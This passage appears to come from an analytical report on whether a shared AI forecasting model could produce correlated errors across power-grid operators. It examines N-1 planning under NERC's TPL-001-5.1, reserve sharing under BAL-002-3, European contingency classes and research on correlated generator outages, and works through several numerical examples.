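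Attackers can also exploit a shared component. In May 2023, attackers breached 22 Danish companies within days through flaws in a widely used firewall, according to CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023). Many companies disconnected from the internet to contain the attack. The attack didn't involve AI, but a weakness in a shared model could expose its users in much the same way. Buying a model from a different company may give less protection than it appears to. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of models trained on one stronger model's outputs shared more weaknesses than the models they were built from.

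### Five conditions for a shortfall

Most model errors never cost anyone any electricity. For a wrong answer from a shared model to leave several operators short of power at once, five things have to be true:

1. The operators rely on the same model.
2. Its errors affect them at the same time.
3. The errors change what the operators do.
4. The resulting errors in megawatts point the same way.
5. Together they exceed the spare capacity available.

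There is no public count of how often operators rely on the same model. Faulty weather data fed into unrelated models can also meet the remaining conditions, and a rule based only on model names would not cover those cases.

Whether errors coincide depends on what the model does. An update or an outage reaches all users within hours, whatever the weather. Forecasting errors are likely to coincide only among neighbouring operators with the same weather. Errors in long-term planning can be made years apart and still cause harm at the same time. For example, one operator might approve a badly modelled power plant in 2027 and another in 2029, and both mistakes could cause damage in the same storm in 2031.

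The strongest objection to this scenario is that the model's errors will be caught before anyone acts on them. Human operators make the decisions, as PJM's chief strategy officer insists, and engineers can check a proposed action against the physics of the grid. These are real protections. A power-flow calculation will show that a plan would overload a line, however confidently a language model recommends it.

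But a physics check tests whether a plan would work if the forecast is right. Suppose an operator expects demand of 40,000 megawatts and schedules enough plants to meet it. The plan balances, no line is overloaded, and the check passes. If demand then reaches 42,000 megawatts, the operator has to find another 2,000. Similarly, if a power plant is out but its outage report is missing, the calculation will treat the plant as available.

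Human reviewers can catch such mistakes, particularly if they have another source of information, but reviewers at different operators may miss the same ones. If five reviewers each catch 90% of a model's errors, all five will miss one error in 100,000 if their oversights are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same ones. Reid and colleagues also list automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions, among the things organisations need to consider. An operator who phones a neighbour and hears the same forecast may become more confident in it, even though both forecasts came from one model.

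Review and physics checks catch many AI errors, especially proposed actions that would violate physical limits. They are much less effective against plausible errors in the forecasts and summaries that people base decisions on. Forecasting and summarizing are also the most common uses of AI in grid work today.

Even when operators act on a shared model's errors, the effects may cancel out. If a weather model places a storm 100 miles too far north, the northern operator will expect too much wind power and the southern one too little. The lines between them may then be able to carry the southern surplus north to cover the shortage. But a summary that leaves out planned outages nearly always makes the grid look stronger than it is, so operators who use the same summariser will tend to err in the same direction. If the model itself goes down, the effect has no particular direction and depends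 on what staff do without it.

Finally, the combined error has to exceed the margin, and usually it won't. Suppose five connected operators each underestimate demand by 400 megawatts, for a total of 2,000, and together have 3,000 megawatts of usable spare capacity. No customer loses power. If a 1,400-megawatt plant then trips, they need 3,400 megawatts and are 400 short. With accurate forecasts, they could have covered the loss of the plant. An operator that sees demand running above forecast in the morning can often start extra plants or buy power before the evening peak, but this is harder if its neighbours have discovered the same error and want the same power.

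Multiplying the average probabilities of these conditions understates the danger, because the conditions tend to hold at the same time. Suppose a shared model has already given several operators the same wrong answer, and each of the other four conditions has a 10% chance of holding in an ordinary week and a 50% chance in an extreme week, with a heat wave or a severe freeze. Suppose also that one week in 50 is extreme, and that the conditions are independent within either kind of week. Each condition then holds 10.8% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a shortfall for about one such error in 7,350. The correct figure is one in 740, ten times as high, and extreme weeks account for 93% of it. The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with extreme weeks as the hard cases.

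There is no well-known case of a shared AI model causing a shortfall on a power grid. That is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if operators had used these tools widely for decades. An investigator might also miss such a case, because with records as poor as those Wilden's expert described, a shared error could look like several ordinary bad forecasts on a difficult day.

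## Planning for the loss of any single element

Whether a grid can withstand an error that several operators share depends partly on which failures its planners prepared for. In North America, the main planning standard is TPL-001-5.1, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, which took effect on 1 July 2023. It requires planners to model their part of the high-voltage grid on a computer and test the model every year against a list of contingencies. The tests cover the next five years in some detail and at least one later year. Control rooms apply the N-1 rule day to day under separate standards.

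### The list of contingencies

For each contingency, the planner removes the failed equipment from the simulated grid and checks that the rest meets the requirements. The grid must stay stable, without cascading failures. Every remaining line and transformer must stay within its rating, and voltages must stay within set limits. In the standard, P0 is the intact grid, and the failures fall into seven categories. In the table, a fault is a short circuit, and "other customers" are customers the failed equipment did not serve directly.

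| Category | What the planner simulates | May the plan cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, voltage-control device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | A line section opening without a fault, or a fault inside a substation | Sometimes |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, then adjustments, then a P1 loss | No, with a narrow exception |
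| P4 | A fault, and a circuit breaker that sticks | Mostly only at 300 kilovolts or below |
| P5 | A fault, and the failure of a protection component that has no backup | Only at 300 kilovolts or below |
| P6 | Loss of a line or transformer, then adjustments, then loss of another | Yes |
| P7 | Loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

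P1 and P2 are N-1 in the ordinary sense. P3 and P6 involve two losses, but the planner may assume that operators have time to respond to the first loss before the second happens. Operators might start another generator or reroute power so that the grid can again withstand a single loss.

In P4, P5 and P7, one physical event takes several pieces of equipment out of service together. Suppose lightning strikes a line. Normally the breakers at each end open and only that line is lost. If one breaker sticks, breakers farther away have to open instead, and they disconnect healthy equipment along with the line. The result is similar if the breaker works but the relay that should have triggered it does not. In P7, two circuits share towers, so whatever brings down a tower can take out both.

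### Events to fix and events to study

P1 to P7 are "planning events". If the simulated grid fails the test for any of them, the planner must write a corrective action plan, which lists remedies with a timetable. A remedy might be a new line, a change to the protection equipment or a new operating procedure.

The standard also lists "extreme events", for which the requirements are less strict. Planners must simulate the ones they expect to have the most severe effects and explain why they chose them. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to implement any.

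Some extreme events are local, such as the loss of a whole substation or of every generating unit at a power station. Others could affect a wide area. Under the standard, planners consider the loss of two power stations because of a pipeline failure, a wildfire, severe weather or "a successful cyber attack". They also consider the shutdown of nuclear plants for a day or more because of a common cause, such as "problems with similarly designed plants". This entry is the closest to a shared AI model, since plants hundreds of miles apart, with no electrical fault between them, may have to shut down at the same time because they have the same design.

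Regulators have had to decide how rare an event must be to count as extreme. The hardest case was a three-phase fault, a short circuit across all three wires of a line, combined with the failure of a protection component that has no backup. When NERC submitted the standard in 2018, it argued from its records that such events were rare. Among more than 12,000 cases since 2011 in which protection equipment had operated incorrectly, only 28 involved three-phase faults. The breakers were slow in 18 of those and failed to operate in the other 10, none of which led to a disturbance large enough to require a report. In its proposed rule, *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2019), FERC was "not persuaded" that rarity excused planners from fixing a weakness that could cause a cascade, and it wanted corrective plans.

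The commission backed down in its final rule, FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020), and left the combination on the list of extreme events. Its reasoning suggests how it might treat a shared model. Nobody disputed that the consequences could be severe, but the commission decided that the low number of actual failures outweighed them.

### Where independence comes in

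N-1 is a deterministic test and computes no probabilities, so it does not assume that failures are independent in the way a formula would. A line that trips every month and a transformer that fails once in fifty years get the same treatment: the planner removes each in turn and checks whether the grid can cope. A grid that passes has survived every event on the list, but the result does not estimate how often customers will lose power.

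The list reflects an assumption that failures are independent, because it omits some combinations of failures and assigns a lighter duty to others. For example, losing two lines is a planning event if there is time to adjust the system between the losses. Without that time, it is an extreme event, which carries the lighter duty, unless the lines share a tower or another listed cause connects them. This distinction makes sense if unrelated failures rarely happen so close together.

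Planning for single losses is well justified when failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that two lines each trip once a year, independently, and that operators need half an hour to adjust after a loss. One line will trip within half an hour of the other about once in 8,760 years, and few people would pay for a new line to guard against that. But if 1% of each line's trips come from a cause that trips both, the two will trip together about once a century. A planner who left the pair off the list because double failures are rare would underestimate their frequency by a factor of nearly 90, and the N-1 test would not reveal the mistake.

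The European rules make this reasoning more explicit. European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs how transmission companies operate the grid, sorts contingencies into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Example | Must operators prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Loss of a single branch or injection | One line or one generating unit | Yes, with minor exceptions |
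| Exceptional | Several simultaneous contingencies with a common cause | Two lines on one tower | If conditions make it much more likely, or its impact is high |
| Out-of-range | Several simultaneous contingencies without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the system's reference incident | Two independent lines | No |

These definitions contain no probabilities either. But ENTSO-E's *Supporting document to the CSA and RAOC methodologies* (2018), in which the transmission companies explain how they apply the classes, calls probability "an underlying element" of them. The companies judge out-of-range contingencies to be so unlikely that operators will never monitor or cover them. They considered replacing the classes with a full calculation of risk but decided the methods were not mature enough. One difficulty was a lack of historical data, especially on exceptional contingencies,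 where a good estimate would matter most.

For exceptional contingencies, operators look for circumstances that make the common cause more likely. They may add the loss of two lines on one tower to the contingency list when a storm approaches and remove it when the storm passes. ENTSO-E also mentions "generic malfunction", meaning that a type of equipment turns out to be less reliable than expected. A defect in software that controls batteries at many sites would seem to fit. If the defect disconnected them all at once, one cause would produce several simultaneous losses.

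A wrong forecast fits the contingency classes less well, because both the European and American rules define a contingency as a loss of equipment, and a bad forecast can harm several operators while all the equipment works. ENTSO-E acknowledges part of this problem when it notes that forecast deviations can put a grid in breach of N-1 "without any occurrence of a contingency". Operators must then act to restore the margin. But the classes still don't cover a forecast error that affects several companies at once.

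### Should a shared model be on the list?

Nobody quoted here has proposed adding an AI model to TPL-001-5.1, but the existing categories suggest an argument for it:

1. The list includes failures of equipment that carries no power to customers, if those failures can harm the grid.
2. When one cause can produce several failures, the list treats them as a single event.
3. A shared model can cause several operators to err at the same time.
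4. Such errors are likely enough, and large enough, to be worth planning for.
5. Planners should therefore test the failure of a shared model as a single event.

The standard supports the first two premises well. A footnote to P5 lists the protection components that planners must consider, including relays, communications systems and the batteries that power them. P4, P5 and P7 all group failures by their cause. The third premise is plausible for the reasons given in the previous section, though how often it holds depends on how many operators share a model and what they use it for.

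The fourth premise is much weaker. There is no count of shared-model failures on the grid comparable to NERC's count of 10 failed breakers, and no measurement of their effect in megawatts. If 10 recorded failures in about eight years did not justify corrective plans, a type of failure with no record is unlikely to. Unlike protection equipment, shared AI models have almost no history from which to judge how rare their failures are. That is a fair reason to study these failures, but it doesn't show that they are common enough to justify new power lines.

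The history of P5 suggests how long a change might take even with good evidence. Le and Kidney, in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, trace it to three disturbances between June 2004 and February 2008, each involving the failure of a single protection component. NERC warned the industry in 2009. It then gathered data on the protection of nearly 4,000 substation connection points and reported in 2015 that the risk deserved action. The revised standard won approval in 2020, and the duty to write corrective plans for these failures began in July 2025, 21 years after the first disturbance. Suppliers replace AI models many times in such a period.

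Under P5, as Le and Kidney explain, the planner simulates a component's failure, and if the grid copes, the component may not need a backup. Some components are exempt from the simulation if a control centre monitors them and would learn of a failure. A rule for shared models could work the same way, exempting a forecasting tool that an operator constantly checks against measured demand. Such checks would be easier for a forecast of the next hour than for one of demand in five years.

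### Software and grid elements

One objection is that N-1 concerns the loss of grid elements, and software is not a grid element. The P5 footnote partly answers this, since planners must already consider the failure of a relay or a communications channel, which is not a power line either. But P5 begins with a fault on a specific piece of equipment, and the planner can work out which breakers will open when the protection fails. The consequences of a forecasting model's failure can't be listed in the same way. To simulate it, someone would first have to choose the size and location of the error, for example demand 5% above forecast in three neighbouring areas. That is possible, but it requires a judgement that the present categories mostly avoid.

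A related objection is that losing a model's advice does not trip any equipment. This holds for most service interruptions, when staff can go back to doing the work themselves, and it is a good reason not to treat a model outage as equivalent to losing a generator.

N-1 planning is less effective against wrong advice. NERC requires planners' models to include demand forecasts, so an N-1 test, like the physics checks described earlier, is only as good as the forecast it uses.

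### Two neighbours with one wrong forecast

In this invented example, East and West are neighbouring operators planning in 2026 for the summer of 2031. Each expects a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts, which it will meet with 4,100 megawatts of its own generation and 900 megawatts imported from a region to the north. Each operator has its own two lines to that region, and either line can carry 1,000 megawatts. Each operator also has 200 megawatts of backup generation, and a link between the two areas lets one help the other.

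East's planner simulates the loss of one northern line. The other line carries all 900 megawatts, which is within its rating, so East passes. West passes in the same way, so neither has any reason to build a third line.

Both planners, however, used tools built on the same upstream model to estimate data centre growth, and their estimates were too low. On the hottest afternoon of 2031, demand reaches 5,400 megawatts in each area. The table compares East's position with what it would have been if West's forecast had been right.

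| East's position, in megawatts | Both forecasts right | Only East's wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 5,000 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Own main generation | 4,100 | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Own backup generation | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Help from West | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imports from the north | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Room on one northern line if the other trips | 100 | 0 | −100 |

If only East is wrong, West can lend it 100 megawatts of backup generation, and East can still lose a line safely. If both are wrong, West needs all its backup generation for itself. East's two lines carry 550 megawatts each, and no alarm sounds because neither is overloaded. But if one trips, the other must carry 1,100, and East must either cut off 100 megawatts of customers or run the line above its rating. West has the same problem on the same afternoon. Neither could have planned on a 100-megawatt cut, because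 the narrow exception for single losses caps such cuts at 75 megawatts in the United States.

Two operators that share a forecast are much more likely to be wrong at the same time, but each operator's N-1 test gives the same result whether or not they share one.

The error might not last until 2031. Planners repeat the assessment every year and would probably see data centres growing faster than expected. Whether they could act in time would depend on how long a new line or power plant took to build.

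The standard does require planners to run sensitivity cases, in which they change one or more assumptions, which can include forecast demand, enough to put the grid under stress. East's planner might well test demand of 5,400 megawatts. But if the planner left West's demand at 5,000, West would still have 100 megawatts to lend in the test, and East would pass again. Even if East failed, it would not have to act on that result alone, because planners don't need a corrective plan for a problem that appears in only one sensitivity case. If the problem appears in several, they must act or explain why they don't need to.

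NERC requires neighbouring planners to coordinate their lists of contingencies, so that each tests losses on the other's system that could affect its own. It does not require them to coordinate sensitivity cases, where an error in a shared forecast would show up.

AI could also affect the N-1 calculation itself. Neural networks can predict the flows on a grid much faster than the conventional method. Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, tested several of them on two small standard grids. In most cases, disconnecting a single line increased the models' squared error by a factor of 10 to 100. For one network on the smaller grid, it rose from 0.051 to 1.467, but only to 0.078 when about a tenth of the training examples included a disconnected line. So the weakness was fairly simple to fix, and newer models may not have it.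 But operators that bought the same badly trained screening tool could all miss the same kinds of overload. They could recheck the most important cases with the conventional calculation, which has almost no such error.

### Whether the extreme-event list already covers it

The extreme-event list has an open clause for "other events based upon operating experience" that might disturb a wide area. A planner who wanted to study a shared model could rely on this clause together with the entries on cyber attacks and similar nuclear plants, in which case the standard would need no amendment.

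The clause permits a study of a shared model's failure but hardly requires one. Planners choose which extreme events to simulate, and operating experience includes no well-known failure of this kind. Cyber attack is listed only as one possible cause of losing two power stations, so an attack that corrupted several operators' forecasts without stopping a power station would not clearly count.

Events on the list have not always received attention either. Cyber attacks were already on it in 2023, when NERC said that a coordinated attack and its effect on the grid "is not currently or generally studied" as standard practice, Utility Dive reported. To remedy this, a NERC white paper (2023) proposed a framework for bringing cyber risks into transmission planning, partly by studying a wider range of contingencies. Severe weather was also on the list, yet NERC has since written a separate standard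 for extreme heat and cold, TPL-008-1, to fill what *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) describes as a gap in the existing one.

The objection is therefore right about what the text says but wrong about what planners will do. Adding an entry that reads "failure of a shared AI model" might not help, because planners would still have to decide what to simulate. It would probably be more useful for neighbouring planners that rely on the same forecast to run one sensitivity case together, with demand above forecast in all their areas at once. They could use their existing simulation models, and the case would work equally well if the shared error came from a weather service.

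## Reserve sharing and what correlation does to it

N-1 tests check whether the network can carry power after a failure. Contingency reserve has to replace the power lost when a large plant trips. Operators save money by pooling this reserve, because their largest losses rarely happen at the same time. Pooling therefore depends more directly than N-1 planning does on those losses being independent.

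### What the standard requires

NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, numbered BAL-002-3, applies to operators that balance an area and to reserve sharing groups. It has three main requirements:

1. Before anything fails, the operator or group must work out its most severe single contingency and prepare to have at least that much contingency reserve available.
2. After a large sudden loss, it must restore the balance between supply and demand within 15 minutes.
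3. It must then rebuild its reserve within a further 90 minutes.

Suppose an operator's largest plant produces 1,000 megawatts and its largest import line carries 1,200. It needs at least 1,200 megawatts of reserve, because a single fault could disconnect the line.

The area control error measures balance. It is roughly the difference between the power an operator is exchanging with its neighbours and the power it had scheduled to exchange, adjusted for frequency. After the loss, the operator must bring the error back to zero, or only to its level before the loss if the operator was already short.

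The 15-minute limit applies only to certain shortages. FERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* (2017), the order that approved the previous version, gives NERC's definition of the events that qualify. The loss must be sudden and must come from the loss of a generator, a failure of transmission equipment, or the unexpected return of demand whose reduction the operator was using as a resource. Its size must normally be between 80% and 100% of the most severe single contingency, though a lower fixed threshold applies to some large operators. A demand forecast that proves 1,000 megawatts too low over an afternoon doesn't qualify, even though it can leave an operator as short of power as losing a 1,000-megawatt plant would.

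### Why a group can hold less than its members

A reserve sharing group is two or more operators that maintain, allocate and supply reserve together, according to the NERC glossary entry reproduced in OpenEI's *Reserve Sharing Group*. NERC applies the standard to the group as a whole, so the group needs enough reserve to cover its largest single loss. That is usually far less than the sum of its members' largest losses.

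The Western Power Pool's *Reserve Sharing Program Documentation* (2026) shows that members have cut the reserve NERC requires of them by more than 90% by joining the pool. The pool has 33 balancing areas, from Alberta to New Mexico. Their largest single losses range from little more than 100 megawatts to 1,600, and add up to about 18,000. The pool's most severe single contingency is only the largest of these losses at the time, with a long-term limit of 1,600 megawatts.

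The pool chooses to hold more than this minimum. Since 1 September 2026, it has set a baseline reserve of twice the previous year's average largest loss and divided it among members according to their shares of generation and demand. If the average loss was 1,500 megawatts, the members would together hold 3,000 megawatts, and a member with a 5% share would hold 150. On its own, that member might need 600 megawatts to cover its largest plant. The pool adds reserve in any zone where power lines could not deliver enough help from outside.

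When a member loses a plant, it must commit its own share of the reserve before drawing on anyone else's. A central computer system handles the requests and recalculates each member's obligation at least every six seconds. Every member therefore depends on this system, and the pool has written procedures for working without it. These procedures cover a loss of service or communications, which is easier to recognise than incorrect output.

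### When losses exceed the reserve

Under Requirement R1.3.2 of the standard, the 15-minute deadline does not apply when combined losses exceed the most severe single contingency. The losses can come from several failures that combine into one event, or from separate events within 105 minutes, the total time allowed for recovering from an event and rebuilding the reserve.

Because of the exemption, this standard sets no recovery deadline in the situation where the assumption of independence fails. Other standards still limit how long an operator can remain out of balance. Without the exemption, an operator could be fined for failing to cover 1,800 megawatts when the rules required it to prepare for 1,000, which would be harsh.

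When FERC considered the earlier version, it worried that an operator could keep "leaning on the system" by drawing power from neighbours instead of restoring its own balance. It also questioned whether every excess loss, however small, deserved an exemption. Industry groups replied that removing the exemption would in effect require operators to prepare for two large failures at once. They estimated that doubling contingency reserve across North America would cost $150 million to $200 million a year. They also noted that operators had recovered within 15 minutes from 91 of the 95 excess losses between 2012 and 2015.

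In a related argument about the time allowed for rebuilding reserve, the same groups cited an estimate that four large generators in the eastern grid would trip at random within two hours only once in 350 years. They described such trips as "multiple independent generation losses" and excluded catastrophic transmission failures. The estimate may be reasonable for unrelated trips, but it does not cover trips with a common cause.

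FERC approved the exemption but found that the comments did "not fully resolve open questions" and ordered a study. NERC's response, the *Informational Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (January 2020), covers January 2018 to September 2019. In that period, operators and groups reported 245 losses within the limit and recovered from all of them in time. They also reported 17 losses above the limit and recovered from 10 of those within 15 minutes. The other seven all happened to one small operator that had generators but no customers. Each time, several of its units tripped within a minute of one another, which suggests a shared cause, and the operator could not cancel its scheduled deliveries quickly enough. NERC found no harm to reliability.

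This is good evidence that the grid can absorb an excess loss at one operator. Only one of the 17 was connected with an energy emergency, so neighbours generally seem to have had power to spare. The data are much weaker evidence of what happens when several neighbours are short of power at the same time, and they don't cover forecast errors.

### The western rule and Europe's reference incident

The western grid used to have a stricter minimum. *Contingency Reserve*, a standard from the region's reliability body, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), required reserves equal to the most severe single contingency or to 3% of demand plus 3% of generation, whichever was greater. For a group with 60,000 megawatts each of demand and generation, the second amount would be 3,600 megawatts.

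In a paper proposing to retire the rule, WECC (2025) traced the percentages to negotiations in the 1990s and reported that no technical study had shown that the extra reserve made the grid more reliable. It argued that the capacity would be more useful supporting wind and solar power. FERC approved the retirement on 14 April 2026, effective 1 July (WECC, *Standards Projects Completed*).

In continental Europe, the regulation that defines the contingency classes also sets a "reference incident" of 3,000 megawatts. Transmission companies must jointly hold enough fast-acting reserve to cover it.

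| Rule | Minimum reserve |
|---|---|
| BAL-002-3 | The largest single loss of the operator or group |
| Western rule, until 30 June 2026 | The largest single loss, or 3% of demand plus 3% of generation if greater |
| Western Power Pool, since 1 September 2026 | Twice last year's average largest loss, or the current largest loss if greater |
| Continental Europe | 3,000 megawatts for the whole interconnected area |

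The European figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers the reserve that steadies the frequency within about 30 seconds, before slower reserves take over. But 3,000 megawatts is roughly the output of two very large nuclear units, so the rule provides for two of the largest losses at once, whether or not they have a common cause.

The European regulation also lets the companies size this reserve by probability, so that it would fall short no more than once in 20 years. That calculation would need an estimate of how often large losses coincide. If the companies treated losses with a shared cause as independent, they would make the reserve too small.

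Nobody designed the old western rule to cover failures with a common cause, but its extra reserve would have helped to cover them. The Western Power Pool's doubled starting point provides a similar margin, but the pool's own committee approves the formula, and NERC's standard would allow the pool to hold less.

### Sudden losses in a group of five

Doubling the reserve helps a great deal with independent losses and much less with losses that have a common cause. Suppose, for illustration, that five operators each have a 1% chance of a large loss in a given period. All the losses are the same size, and the group holds enough reserve for one. If the losses are independent, the chance of two or more is

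1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.10%

The first term subtracted is the chance of no loss, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The table accounts for common causes with the beta factor, which is the share of each operator's losses that come from a cause affecting all five operators.

| Chance in a given period | Independent | Beta factor of 10% | Beta factor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more losses, so reserve for one is too little | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.52% |
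| Three or more losses, so reserve for two is too little | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| All five losses | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |

At a beta factor of 10%, a shortage is less than twice as likely as with independent losses, but the shortages are much larger. With independent losses, 99% of shortages involve exactly two operators and leave the group short by one plant's output. At a beta factor of 10%, more than half involve all five operators and leave the group short by four plants' output. The average amount of missing power is therefore about five times as high as with independent losses. At a beta factor of 50%, it is about 20 times as high.

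If the losses are independent, holding reserve for two of them instead of one makes a shortage about 100 times rarer. At a beta factor of 10%, the extra reserve cuts the risk by less than half, and at 50% it makes almost no difference. The group would do better to find and remove the common cause, or to keep it from reaching every member.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a real group, because the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always affects every member. A shared AI model is also unlikely to cause sudden losses unless it controls equipment directly.

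### Forecast errors in a group of five

A shared model is more likely to affect a group through its forecasts. Suppose each of the five operators forecasts demand with a typical error (standard deviation) of 200 megawatts. If each separately holds enough spare capacity to cover twice that error, it holds 400 megawatts, and the five hold 2,000 in total.

Pooling helps because one operator's surplus can offset another's shortage. The typical error of the group's total demand follows from the correlation formula given earlier for averages:

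pooled standard deviation = 200 × √(5 × [1 + 4ρ])

Here ρ is the correlation between any two operators' errors.

| Correlation | Pooled standard deviation | Capacity needed to cover twice that | Saving from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 MW | 894 MW | 1,106 MW |
| 0.5 | 775 MW | 1,549 MW | 451 MW |
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | None |

At a correlation of 1, all five operators are short at the same time by the same amount, and none has anything to lend.

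A group that underestimates the correlation between its members' forecast errors will set its margin too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, 894 megawatts is too little about 2% of the time when they are independent, about 12% of the time when their correlation is 0.5, and about 19% of the time when it is 1. Real forecast errors may include more extreme values than a bell curve allows, so the true figures could be different.

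BAL-002-3 doesn't require contingency reserve for these errors. Operators normally cover them with other reserves, by starting more plants, or by buying power. But a large enough error can exhaust those options, and the operator may then have to use its contingency reserve.

The Western Power Pool allows this only in the most serious level of energy emergency, when an operator is cutting off customers or about to do so. The member must commit all its own reserve before it can request help from the others. Suppose five members hold 200 megawatts of contingency reserve each. If one of them is 600 megawatts short, its own 200 and 400 from the other members will cover the shortage. If each of the five is 300 megawatts short, they need 1,500 megawatts and have 1,000. They will have to cut off some customers even if no plant trips, and the pool will have no reserve left to replace a plant that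 does.

The rules also relax in such an emergency. A member may count customers it is ready to cut off as part of its reserve, so the pool's total may appear adequate. Under another exemption in NERC's standard, one member in an energy emergency can release the whole group from the 15-minute deadline. That member must have drawn its reserve down below its most severe single contingency and given a recovery plan to its reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the wider area. The exemption is sensible when one operator needs time to recover, but if a shared forecast error has put several in trouble, the group can lose much of its reserve and its recovery deadline at the same time.

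### What a shared model adds to the weather

Neighbouring operators' errors are already correlated through the weather, so comparing a shared model with the independent case in the table is misleading. The relevant measure is how much correlation the model adds.

Suppose that, for each of the five operators, half the variance of the error comes from the weather forecast and half from the demand model, and that the two parts are unrelated. The weather part has a correlation of 0.6 between any two operators. If the demand models err independently of one another, the overall correlation is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the standard deviation of the pooled error is 663 megawatts.

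Suppose all five adopt tools built on the same upstream model, and the correlation between their model errors rises from zero to 0.4. This adds 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, to the overall correlation. If the accuracy of each operator's own forecast doesn't change, the shared model raises the pooled standard deviation by 17%, to 775 megawatts. Comparing this with the independent case would overstate the increase as 73%.

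The increase could be smaller still. If weather accounted for 90% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.8, even a shared model whose errors were identical everywhere would raise the group's typical error by only about 5%. The increase would also be smaller if the operators' separate models already made similar mistakes.

For forecasts of tomorrow's wind power or heating demand, the weather probably does more to correlate operators' errors than a shared model does. But the shared model may be the main reason operators are wrong together when the errors have little to do with weather, such as when five outage-planning assistants misread the same phrase in maintenance reports, or five planning tools underestimate the growth of data centres. Without a shared model, the correlation between the assistants' misreadings might have been close to zero.

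There is another reason to treat the two kinds of correlation differently. A group that sizes its margin from its members' combined past errors has already allowed for the weather they share. But if the members then switch to one upstream model, the errors on record come from the old models. The group could correct its margin for frequent errors within a year or so, but an error that appears only in a severe freeze might take much longer to show up.

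Operators can also see some weather risks coming. When forecasters disagree about a storm's path, an operator can start extra plants in advance. But an error in a shared model may come on a day that nobody expects to be difficult.

A group could estimate how much correlation its shared model adds by rerunning past forecasts with the temperatures and winds that actually occurred, which would remove the errors caused by the weather forecast. If the members' remaining errors were much more correlated than those of their old models on the same days, the shared model would be the likely reason, and the group could increase its margin accordingly.

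## When the grid's own independence assumptions failed

Grid planners have twice had to stop assuming that failures are independent, first for power plants and then for data centres. Both cases show how linked failures can go unnoticed and how long it takes to change reliability rules in response, though neither involved errors by AI models.

### How planners count power plants

Resource adequacy studies determine how much generating capacity a region needs. The most common target in North America allows a shortage of generation on no more than one day in ten years. Planners reduce each plant's outage record, usually for the past five years, to a single probability that the plant will be unavailable when needed. They combine these probabilities to find how likely each total amount of lost capacity is, and compare the result with forecast demand.

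The combining step treats the plants as independent. A 5% outage rate doesn't show whether a plant failed on scattered days or only on the coldest ones. Suppose a region has 100 equal plants, each out 5% of the time. If they fail independently, 20 or more are out together in about one hour in ten million. If each plant is instead out 25% of the time in the coldest 2% of hours and 4.6% of the time otherwise, its average is still 5%, but 20 or more are out together in about one hour in 55.

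Something close to this happened in January 2014. Murphy, Apt and colleagues report in *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* that more than 20% of PJM's capacity was unavailable at the worst point of a long cold spell. PJM asked the public to save power, lowered the voltage on its system and arranged to share reserves with its neighbours.

### Testing the assumption

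Murphy and colleagues published their study in 2018. Other researchers had suspected that plant failures were linked but lacked the data to test the idea. Since 2012, NERC had required most sizeable plants other than wind and solar farms to report their outages, and one of the study's four authors worked there. The study used more than two million reports from 2012 to 2015, covering about 8,000 generating units, or roughly 85% of the capacity in the mainland United States and the Canadian provinces.

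The researchers used these reports to build an hour-by-hour history for every unit. They shuffled each history separately by drawing blocks of consecutive hours from it at random. Shuffling preserves each unit's failure rate and the typical length of its outages, but removes any tendency to fail at the same time as other units. Adding up the shuffled histories shows what a region's outages would look like if failures were independent. The researchers did this 1,000 times for each of eight regions and checked whether the real record contained more large outages than chance could explain. A second test simulated random failures at each unit's historical rate.

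| Regions, out of eight | Full record | Without Hurricane Sandy and January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| With correlated failures | 6 or 7, depending on the test | 5 or 7 |
| Where they threatened the one-in-ten target | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The right-hand column shows that the result did not come entirely from two famous disasters. Linked failures also occurred in every season. In the region that includes much of PJM, 22.6% of capacity was out in the worst hour, four times the average.

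Florida was the only region that passed both tests throughout, and Murphy and colleagues warn that four years of data are too few to rule out the problem in any region. The western grid did nearly as well, but in September 2011, just before the data begin, it lost 7,000 megawatts in one disturbance, more than in any event during the study.

These tests show that failures coincided but not why. The paper suggests storms, interruptions to fuel supplies and defective parts made around the same time as possible causes. The last of these most resembles a shared AI model.

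### Temperature as the shared cause

The next paper looked at one cause directly. In 2019, Murphy, Sowell and Apt, in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, used 23 years of records from 1,845 generators in PJM. Standard methods give a working generator the same chance of failing in every hour. This model lets the chance vary:

P(still working next hour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βX))

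Here X is a list of conditions in that hour, mainly how far the temperature is above or below 18.3°C and how heavy demand is. The weights β measure how much each condition matters, and the researchers estimated them separately for each generator. A second equation of the same form gives the chance that a broken generator stays broken.

The model still treats failures as independent, but only among hours with the same temperature and demand. A cold night raises the risk at hundreds of plants at once, so outages cluster even though no plant affects another. Eckhardt and Lee described the same mechanism for software, and here cold nights are the hard cases.

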